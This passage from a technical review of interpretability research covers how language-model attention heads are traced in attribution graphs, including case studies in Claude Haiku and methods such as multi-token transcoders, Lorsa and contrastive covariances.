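2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores combine a search for any name with a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles.

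The circuit resembles the textbook induction mechanism, but it matches words partly by their kind. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which probably matters when a text mentions several people with titles.

They tested the second step by intervening on the heads that contributed most to the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". In these heads, they scaled the features for names of aunts and uncles at the "Sally" token, but only in the input to the query-key (QK) circuit, so the heads could still copy "Sally" through their values. Removing the features from the keys stopped the induction completely, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. A frozen graph predicts no change from this edit, because it affects only the keys.

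The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads at once. Kamath and colleagues suspected that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by attending to it instead. They called this the "hydra head" effect, which resembles the behavior of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same result by steering fewer than half as many heads. This is good evidence for compensation, although they didn't study the effect in detail.

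### A multiple-choice question

Another prompt asks in which year the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the March graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", and also from the "B" token itself. If the model had wrongly chosen "C", a graph with frozen patterns could have had the same structure with a different letter. Jermyn and colleagues wrote that in this type of question, all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to.

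By searching manually, Ameisen and colleagues had found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features played a crucial role. They could only guess how the features affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues then found a fairly small group of heads that carried the information about "B", and the "correct answer" features raised these heads' scores from the key side in two ways:

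- They interacted with a bias on the query side, which gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.
- They interacted with query features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, which made the tendency stronger.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features on the key side. They weakened the features on the tokens of option B, and in two other runs they also added them to the tokens of option A or option C. The answer changed with the steering, which supports the mechanism, but error terms still obscured how the model identified 1945 as correct.

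The heads have a narrower role on this prompt than elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of them on general text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head seemed to pick out content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, for example in a sentiment classification task or a dialogue. They thought it probably had one general role, but could not describe that role precisely enough to test it.

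### The opposite of "petit"

Given the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, Haiku continues with "grand". The March graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The prompt also activates features for antonyms, which should turn small into large, but the graph cannot show how. Lindsey and colleagues inferred that the antonym features work largely by changing where heads attend. They marked the link with a dotted line in their diagram and described the case as a kind of "counterexample" to their method.

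An intervention experiment showed that the antonym features affect the answer. At the final position, the researchers suppressed these features and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the prompt's language (English, French or Chinese), and the features promoting "large" became weaker. The synonym overtook the antonym only at about four times the inserted features' normal activation, and the main experiment used six times. The experiment did not establish whether the antonym features act on attention patterns or on what the heads copy.

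The July analysis traced the small-to-large edges to a limited set of heads. "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side both contributed to these heads' scores. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and related words such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

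This fits an earlier guess that the model has "opposite heads", whose output-value (OV) circuits reverse the meaning of what they copy. If that guess is right, the March graph included the reversal but omitted the condition for it. The word "contraire" would lead the heads to attend to the adjective, whose meaning they then reverse.

### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

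They traced each answer backwards. "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Up to this point, the features mostly explain the answers. But the "plausible" and "discordant" features both received strong input from the "banana" token, much of it from rather general noun features. These features differed a little between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results.

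The difference lay in the heads. One group, the *concordance heads*, carried the edges in the yellow case, and another group, the *discordance heads*, carried them in the red case. At the colour word, each group's attention to "banana" depended on how the two words matched:

| Query and key features | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Higher | Lower |
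| Red and banana | Lower | Higher |

The group of heads that attends to "banana" copies information from it through that group's OV circuit and writes either "plausible property" or "discordant statement" at the colour word. An edge summed over all heads doesn't show which group attended to "banana", although this determines the answer.

Kamath and colleagues intervened on the yellow prompt by turning one "red" feature up and one "yellow" feature down in the query-side input to both groups of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. In further tests, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several heads together strengthened the effect.

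Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggested that several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331, for example, without calculating the product.

The same heads also responded to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for the second number. A 5 raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and a 6 did the reverse. Here too, the model showed no clear sign of first calculating the sum and then comparing it with 23.

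### When an intervention disagrees with the graph

Researchers usually test an attribution graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If the attention patterns can also change, the measured effects can differ from the predictions even when every edge is exact.

The frozen graph predicts how the copied content changes under the original pattern weights, and leaves out any change in the weights themselves.

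Predictions made with a frozen attention pattern can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a head attends to three answer options and gives option B a weight of 0.9. Per unit of attention weight, option B adds 4 to the "B" logit and the other options add nothing, so the head contributes 3.6. Now suppose that strengthening a feature at option B raises the 4 to 5, but also lowers B's attention score, so that its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With the pattern frozen, the logit is predicted to rise by 0.9, but the head's contribution actually falls by 1.1, from 3.6 to 2.5.

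The perturbation experiments in *Circuit Tracing* could not reveal such cases, because Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed there too. They noted that such an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, since it measures the same linear effect that the graph already contains. The experiment is more informative for longer chains. If the graph has one feature exciting a second and the second exciting a third, suppressing the first will lower the second almost automatically, but it may not lower the third.

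Attention doesn't account for every disagreement, however. In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, with attention patterns frozen in both. One layer later, the changes were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers. Attention patterns cannot explain these discrepancies, because they were the same in both models. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an intervention can depart from the graph because mechanisms the graph misses overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect path in the graph doesn't exist in the original model.

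Running an intervention once with attention patterns fixed and once with them free would show how much of its effect comes from changes in those patterns. Kamath and colleagues did something close to this in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, where they froze the heads they were not steering.

### Prompts on which a frozen pattern is enough

On many prompts, the interesting computation is in the MLP layers or in what the attention heads copy, and a graph with frozen patterns shows it well. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step through Texas, and it doesn't depend on knowing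 why a head attended to "Dallas".

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in the open model Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. The most likely next token changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%.

Addition is an even clearer case. For 36 + 59, the graph contains one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. In the second pathway, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5. Attention brings information about the two numbers to the equals sign, where features compute the sum. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit.

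The graphs also led to discoveries that would have been hard to guess. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Haiku often activates features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When Lindsey and colleagues injected features for chosen words in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

They also noticed that in many pruned graphs, the final position has nodes in all layers, while earlier positions have them only in the early layers. This suggests that attention often fetches the needed information in the early layers, and that most later computation happens at the final position. The observation may be somewhat biased, though, because pruning removes features at earlier positions whose only role is to attract attention in later layers.

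The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention was only one reason for the failures, along with large error terms and graphs too complex to summarise, so this figure doesn't show how often frozen attention patterns were the problem.

Hanna and colleagues released an open-source library that also freezes attention patterns and handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. They acknowledge that its circuits often miss features relevant to attention, but consider its exact edges more accurate than gradient estimates.

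To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues built their July graphs with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, attributions through the MLP layers were no longer linear and could be valid only close to the prompt under study.

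## Methods that put attention back into feature circuits, 2025 to 2026

Kamath and colleagues explained attention scores with the same sum over feature pairs that the 2024 studies used. To decide which scores to explain, they first had to identify the heads that carried each edge, which required changing where features are placed in the model.

### Which heads carried an edge

In the March graphs, an edge can join two features many layers apart. Even across five layers of GPT-2 small, about 371,000 sequences of heads could connect them. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem, because their features' outputs still have to pass through later attention layers.

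Kamath and colleagues thought a search algorithm might find the important sequences of heads, but they avoided the search by placing features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer. Over the same five layers, a researcher considers 60 heads, twelve at a time. Information can still move through a chain of heads, but the graph now shows a feature at each step.

Take a feature $s$ at position $j$ and a feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder directions $d_s$ and $d_t$. The edge between them has one part that runs through attention, one that runs through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is

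$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\,\big(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\big),$$

and each term of the sum is the *head loading* of one head.

Suppose the two activations are 2 and 3, and two heads each have an output-value (OV) term of 0.5. One head gives position $j$ a weight of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so their loadings are 2.7 and 0.3. Both heads would copy the feature equally well, but the first accounts for 90% of the edge because of where it attends, so its score is the one to explain.

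Head loadings, like the 2024 procedure of Ge and colleagues, can miss heads whose importance comes from attending elsewhere. For example, someone who had studied only the "yellow" banana prompt would have had little reason to look at the discordance heads.

### Three places to put the features

Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of placing features at every layer:

- *Multi-token transcoders* replace attention layers with features that move between positions.
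- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on attention outputs add attention features to a graph that already has cross-layer transcoders.
- SAEs on the residual stream describe the whole stream at each layer, and gradients give the edges between neighbouring layers.

Kamath and colleagues chose residual-stream SAEs because they found that error nodes dominated the attributions with the other two options. A transcoder or an attention dictionary reconstructs only what one layer adds to the stream. Whatever it misses stays in the stream, so by layer 10 the stream can contain the errors of ten attention layers and ten MLP layers. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs the whole stream at each layer, which leaves a single error there.

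The drawbacks are that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear and that the edges no longer add up to a feature's activation. In a transcoder graph, the encoder is part of the replacement model, and a feature's inputs sum to what the encoder reads. The encoder of a residual-stream SAE only detects which features are active, so Kamath and colleagues leave it out of the edges. Even in a model without MLPs, the edges into feature $t$ would sum to $a_t$ times the stream's component along $d_t$, which includes any overlap with other active features.

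### Moving features with mixtures of patterns

Multi-token transcoders came from Jermyn and colleagues, who designed them to test the attention superposition hypothesis in a real language model. A multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream over a whole text and predicts either the output of the attention layer or the stream after the full layer. Each feature $f$ works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation $a_{f,j}$ at every source position $j$, as in an SAE.
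2. The feature moves to other positions with a pattern of its own, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads:

$$A^f_{ij} = m_{f,0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h m_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}.$$

3. A decoder writes the feature's direction at the destination, with strength $\sum_j A^f_{ij}\, a_{f,j}$.

Training sets the weights $m_{f,h}$, which are then the same for every prompt. The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when source and destination are the same position and 0 otherwise, so a feature can also stay where it is and behave like an MLP feature. Attention output SAEs show only where a feature arrives, while a multi-token transcoder shows both its source and its destination.

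Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to whatever is surprising in its context, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, often with nearly identical weights. Another common type attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single softmax can't produce a negative weight, so this pattern requires a combination of heads. The researchers didn't know what it was for, but suggested it might detect changes between consecutive tokens.

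To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features as the version with mixtures of heads. Mixtures have more freedom to fit the data, which could explain part of the gap. However, the single-head features were also harder to interpret and connected seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. This would be expected if a head's pattern combines several behaviours, since a feature tied to that head has to take all of them. Jermyn and colleagues treated the result as moderate evidence for superposition.

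#### Whether place and content belong together

In 2024, Wynroe and Sharkey had been unsure how far they could treat the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits as independent. Jermyn and colleagues reasoned that if where a head attends and what it moves are coupled, then features that learn both together should do better than ordinary SAE features sent through heads afterwards. They made two comparisons:

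- They took ordinary SAE features and sent each one through the head that moved it most in a given context. Multi-token features looked somewhat cleaner, but not by much.
- They trained an encoder purely as an SAE, together with a second decoder that moved each of its features through one head. These features were much harder to interpret than multi-token features, even those limited to one head. The errors were comparable or substantially worse, except when very few features were active and the error was high anyway.

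The evidence favours coupling, although the first comparison is weak and both baselines allowed only one head per feature. If that conclusion is right, a dictionary trained only on head outputs will divide attention into the wrong units, even if it reconstructs those outputs accurately.

Jermyn and colleagues also used the mixtures to test how much information one attentional behaviour moves. Features with the same weights share an attention pattern and differ only in content, so a group of them might be a single behaviour that moves many dimensions at once. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly and followed a power law, so there was no natural size for dividing attention into units.

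### Features that span layers

A multi-token transcoder covers one layer at a time. The evidence for features that span layers comes mainly from *attention value SAEs*, which are trained on the joined value vectors of many heads. One such SAE, covering layers 4 and 10, needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs, and its normalised error was about 0.3 lower at equal L0. Jermyn and colleagues picked those layers because they had the clearest induction heads.

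The size of this effect is uncertain because of how Jermyn and colleagues compared one dictionary with two. They added the errors of the two separate dictionaries and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If these errors were simple fractions of the variance, dividing by 2 would be the natural choice, and their formula makes the separate dictionaries look about 41% worse than dividing by 2 would.

Value vectors also don't depend on the attention pattern. If a feature stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, heads in both layers can read it, even if they attend for unrelated reasons. A joint dictionary would need fewer features in that case too.

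A related experiment used attention outputs, which do depend on the attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues built an attention output SAE whose features could span layers and combined it with cross-layer transcoders. This SAE balanced error and sparsity better than separate SAEs for each layer, and gave somewhat simpler attribution graphs. If attention features span layers, placing features at every layer solves the path problem but splits some single behaviours across several nodes.

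### Attempts to model the pattern itself

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried twice to model the patterns as well.

Their first and most ambitious design was an *attention replacement layer*, which has many more heads than the original and learns to give the same output from the same input. Each new head was meant to be one attention feature, with its own QK and OV circuits. To keep the heads simple, they added a penalty for each one of the form

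$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

The limits on $\beta$ determine what counts as one feature. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and every singular value is 1. Two unrelated skip-trigrams have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads but $(2 \times 2)^{0.75}$, or 2.8, in a shared head, so separating them lowers the penalty. An induction behaviour that matches tokens along four QK directions and copies along four OV directions has a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$ in one head. Splitting the copying among four heads would repeat the matching in each and raise the total to $4 \times (4 \times 1)^{0.75}$, or 11.3, so induction has a lower penalty in a single head.

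Some heads in the trained layer learned specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Training large numbers of heads efficiently was difficult, and the design had many settings and no clear measure of which was best. Jermyn and colleagues thought the approach could probably work, but moved on to smaller experiments.

#### QK diagonalization

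The experiment aimed most directly at the pattern was *QK diagonalization*. One encoder turns a head's query into query features, and another turns its key into key features. The model then lets each query feature interact with only one key feature, the one with the same number:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k f_k(i)\, g_k(j) .$$

Here $f_k(i)$ is the activation of query feature $k$ at the destination, and $g_k(j)$ is the activation of key feature $k$ at the source. With 1,000 features on each side, this gives 1,000 possible products, compared with a million in a full table of pairs. The model includes the softmax, and training compares the resulting pattern with the true one, so training takes competition between positions into account.

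Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. The second condition matters because the singular value decomposition already writes any score exactly as a sum of at most that many products. They had trouble meeting both conditions. In almost every variant, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. The rest were dead or rarely active when the model covered a single head, and tended to cancel each other out when it covered a whole layer. Unlike in an autoencoder, adding features didn't lower the error at a given L0.

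The induction features were interpretable, and often did something more abstract than match identical tokens. Some handled induction on surnames, on syllables that start with C or K, or on words for directions.

The failure could come from poor training, but Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of such features can't reproduce attention patterns, plausibly because the same feature often has several partners. Wynroe and Sharkey found a key feature for names that paired with two query features, so a diagonal dictionary has to store that key feature twice. Jermyn and colleagues turned to features with several dimensions, in which each encoder produces a vector and the score is a dot product. Later work on two other methods also found that QK circuits need several dimensions.

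### Lorsa

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the researchers behind the 2024 Othello dictionaries, built a replacement attention layer that worked better. They called it *Lorsa*, for low-rank sparse attention, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They simplified the OV side as far as possible and left the QK side nearly as complicated as before.

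Each Lorsa head $h$ reads a single direction $w_h$ at the source and writes a single direction $d_h$ at the destination. Its activation is therefore one number,

$$a^h_i = \sum_j A^h_{ij}\,(w_h \cdot x_j),$$

which splits exactly into contributions from source positions. At each position, only the most active heads contribute to the output. The queries and keys keep the same number of dimensions as in the original model, and to save parameters, groups of Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. Training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output.

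| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at one position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original and Lorsa | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

Sharing QK circuits between heads was a compromise, as He et al. would have preferred heads with one-dimensional QK and OV circuits. But performance fell sharply when a QK circuit had fewer dimensions than an original head, even with the total number of parameters held constant. It also fell when Lorsa had fewer QK circuits than the layer had heads. He et al. suggested that some behaviours may inherently need several QK dimensions. Induction, for example, has to match many different "the previous token was X" features.

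#### What Lorsa heads do

One head in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you". Its attention pattern depends mainly on query-side features for the current token and key-side features for "you" and the token before it, such as "thank" or "with". The head corresponds almost equally to two of the original induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7. Explaining those two heads separately would have described the same behaviour twice, mixed with whatever else each head does.

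In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found heads for arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", three heads bring information about the 36 to the end of the prompt. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6 and one to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for the 62.

GPT-4o wrote descriptions of random Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M, then used them to predict activations and source positions. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6, significantly lower in 3, and not significantly different in 15. Limiting each head to one output direction therefore gave units that were about as interpretable as SAE features and had the advantage of a single QK circuit each to examine.

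He and colleagues also counted how many original heads were needed to account for at least 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and the remaining eighth needed more. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that about 25% need several heads, not half. These figures support attention superposition, but also show that a single original head is a good unit for many behaviours.

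#### How far the patterns are Lorsa's own

Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa computes its own patterns. He and colleagues checked whether this mattered by training it with three different starting points for the QK circuits:

| QK circuits | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and left unchanged | 12.4% |

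They concluded that Lorsa learns something about attention that isn't in the original QK parameters. The gain is only about one percentage point, though, so Lorsa could perform nearly as well with the original QK circuits.

Lorsa's training loss compares outputs, and different attention patterns can produce the same output. A Lorsa head may therefore reproduce the original heads' output while attending to different positions. Its QK circuit explains why the Lorsa head attends where it does, but this is good evidence about the original model only where the Lorsa and original attention patterns agree.

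Most Lorsa heads were inactive, as are most features in many attention SAEs, and the two methods made similar errors on the same tokens. Heads that shared a QK circuit often had related functions but sometimes had nothing obvious in common, so it is doubtful that each head can be understood separately. In early attempts, He and colleagues also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads in which one head feeds the queries or keys of the other. Induction depends on this kind of composition, so the 2025 work found the parts of a circuit through attention but not how they connect.

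In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that they replaced all the components of a toy transformer with sparse ones and found clean circuits through the whole model. They also discovered a previously undescribed type of head that performs induction on characters within tokens.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues approached the QK circuit without any dictionary. Their method starts from a property that a person thinks a head might use, such as the category of a word. For each query $q$, it takes one key $k_+$ that matches the query in this property and one key $k_-$ that doesn't, and computes

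$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k_-^\top\big].$$

Each average shows which parts of the queries and keys tend to occur together. If other properties are equally common in both sets of keys, their effects cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the chosen property's effect. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the property's directions in query space and the matching directions in key space. The property's number of dimensions is the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

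Lee and colleagues first tried this on single heads that they had trained to find an item by two hidden variables. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the right number for each. Swapping the corresponding parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer separated them correctly. The softmax probably makes such compression tolerable, since small errors in the lower scores hardly affect the pattern.

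#### Categories and boxes

One experiment used 2,000 prompts and the three heads in Llama 3.1-8B that most clearly picked out the items of a requested category from a list. Five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up one dimension each. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use features that the method had not found.

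In a second task, the prompt describes nine objects in nine boxes and asks which box contains a particular object. An attention head can find the box by the object's place in the order (second) or by its identity (jam). Lee and colleagues separated the two by changing either the order or the object in the question. In the heads they examined, order usually took up 2 or 3 of the 128 dimensions, and identity took up 9 or 10. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. The same interventions on Qwen3-4B are in the paper's appendix.

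These dimensions help explain the trouble with QK diagonalization. A dictionary of one-dimensional features could easily represent the categories, but would have to split an object's identity into about ten features that work together.

Lee and colleagues also used the directions to split each attention score. They divided the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and took the dot product of each part with the key at every position in the text. Each dot product is that part's contribution to the key's score. In one example, the order part also favoured the wrong box, and the identity part favoured a different wrong box. The attention pattern after the softmax could easily hide this. The remainder's contribution is the portion of each score that order and identity don't explain. Where the order and identity directions overlap, the split depends on which part the researcher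 removes first.

The main limitation of contrastive covariance is that someone must already know what to look for. It measures only the property used to choose the keys, whereas a list of feature pairs can reveal an unexpected property, such as the concordance heads' comparison of colours. The singular vectors of the QK matrix may offer a way around this. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found that an attention score splits into a few terms only when at least one of the feature pairs the head uses is present. A sparse split could therefore show where to look before anyone has identified the feature.

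### Attention and MLP features in one graph

Changing the model can make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, so that most attention components have exactly zero effect on a given prompt. The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on both the sparse and the ordinary model and computed which heads carried each edge.

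The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs, to account for 90% of an edge. Its graph for "The opposite of 'large' is" involved five heads, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. This largely removes the practical problem of too many paths without requiring SAEs at every layer. However, the circuits belong to the sparse model, and the original GPT-2 may compute the same answers differently.

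The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, kept the original model but replaced its MLP layers with transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsa. The team calls this combination a *complete replacement model*, and both kinds of feature appear as nodes in one graph. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Neuronpedia labels the Lorsa layers "16k" and "k64", which indicates about 16,000 heads per layer with 64 active at each position.

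These graphs contain much of what the 2024 methods lacked. A Lorsa node marks the layer and position where attention acted, so an edge no longer has to sum over long chains of heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node also comes with a list of the features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in query-key pairs. An "Austin" graph for the Dallas prompt can therefore show which features led a head to attend to a particular token and what the head copied from it.

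Each Lorsa head computes its own attention pattern, so the complete replacement model doesn't inherit the original patterns as a graph with frozen attention does. Neither announcement reports how much of the original patterns these heads reproduce, or how much of an attention score the listed features explain. Lorsa heads also apply a softmax to the scores, as other attention heads do, and the explanations don't cover that step.

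Some new work still freezes attention. *DifFRACT* (June 2026) extends circuit tracing to diffusion models that process images and text together. It replaces every MLP with a transcoder, as the language-model graphs do, and treats the attention patterns from the forward pass as constants.
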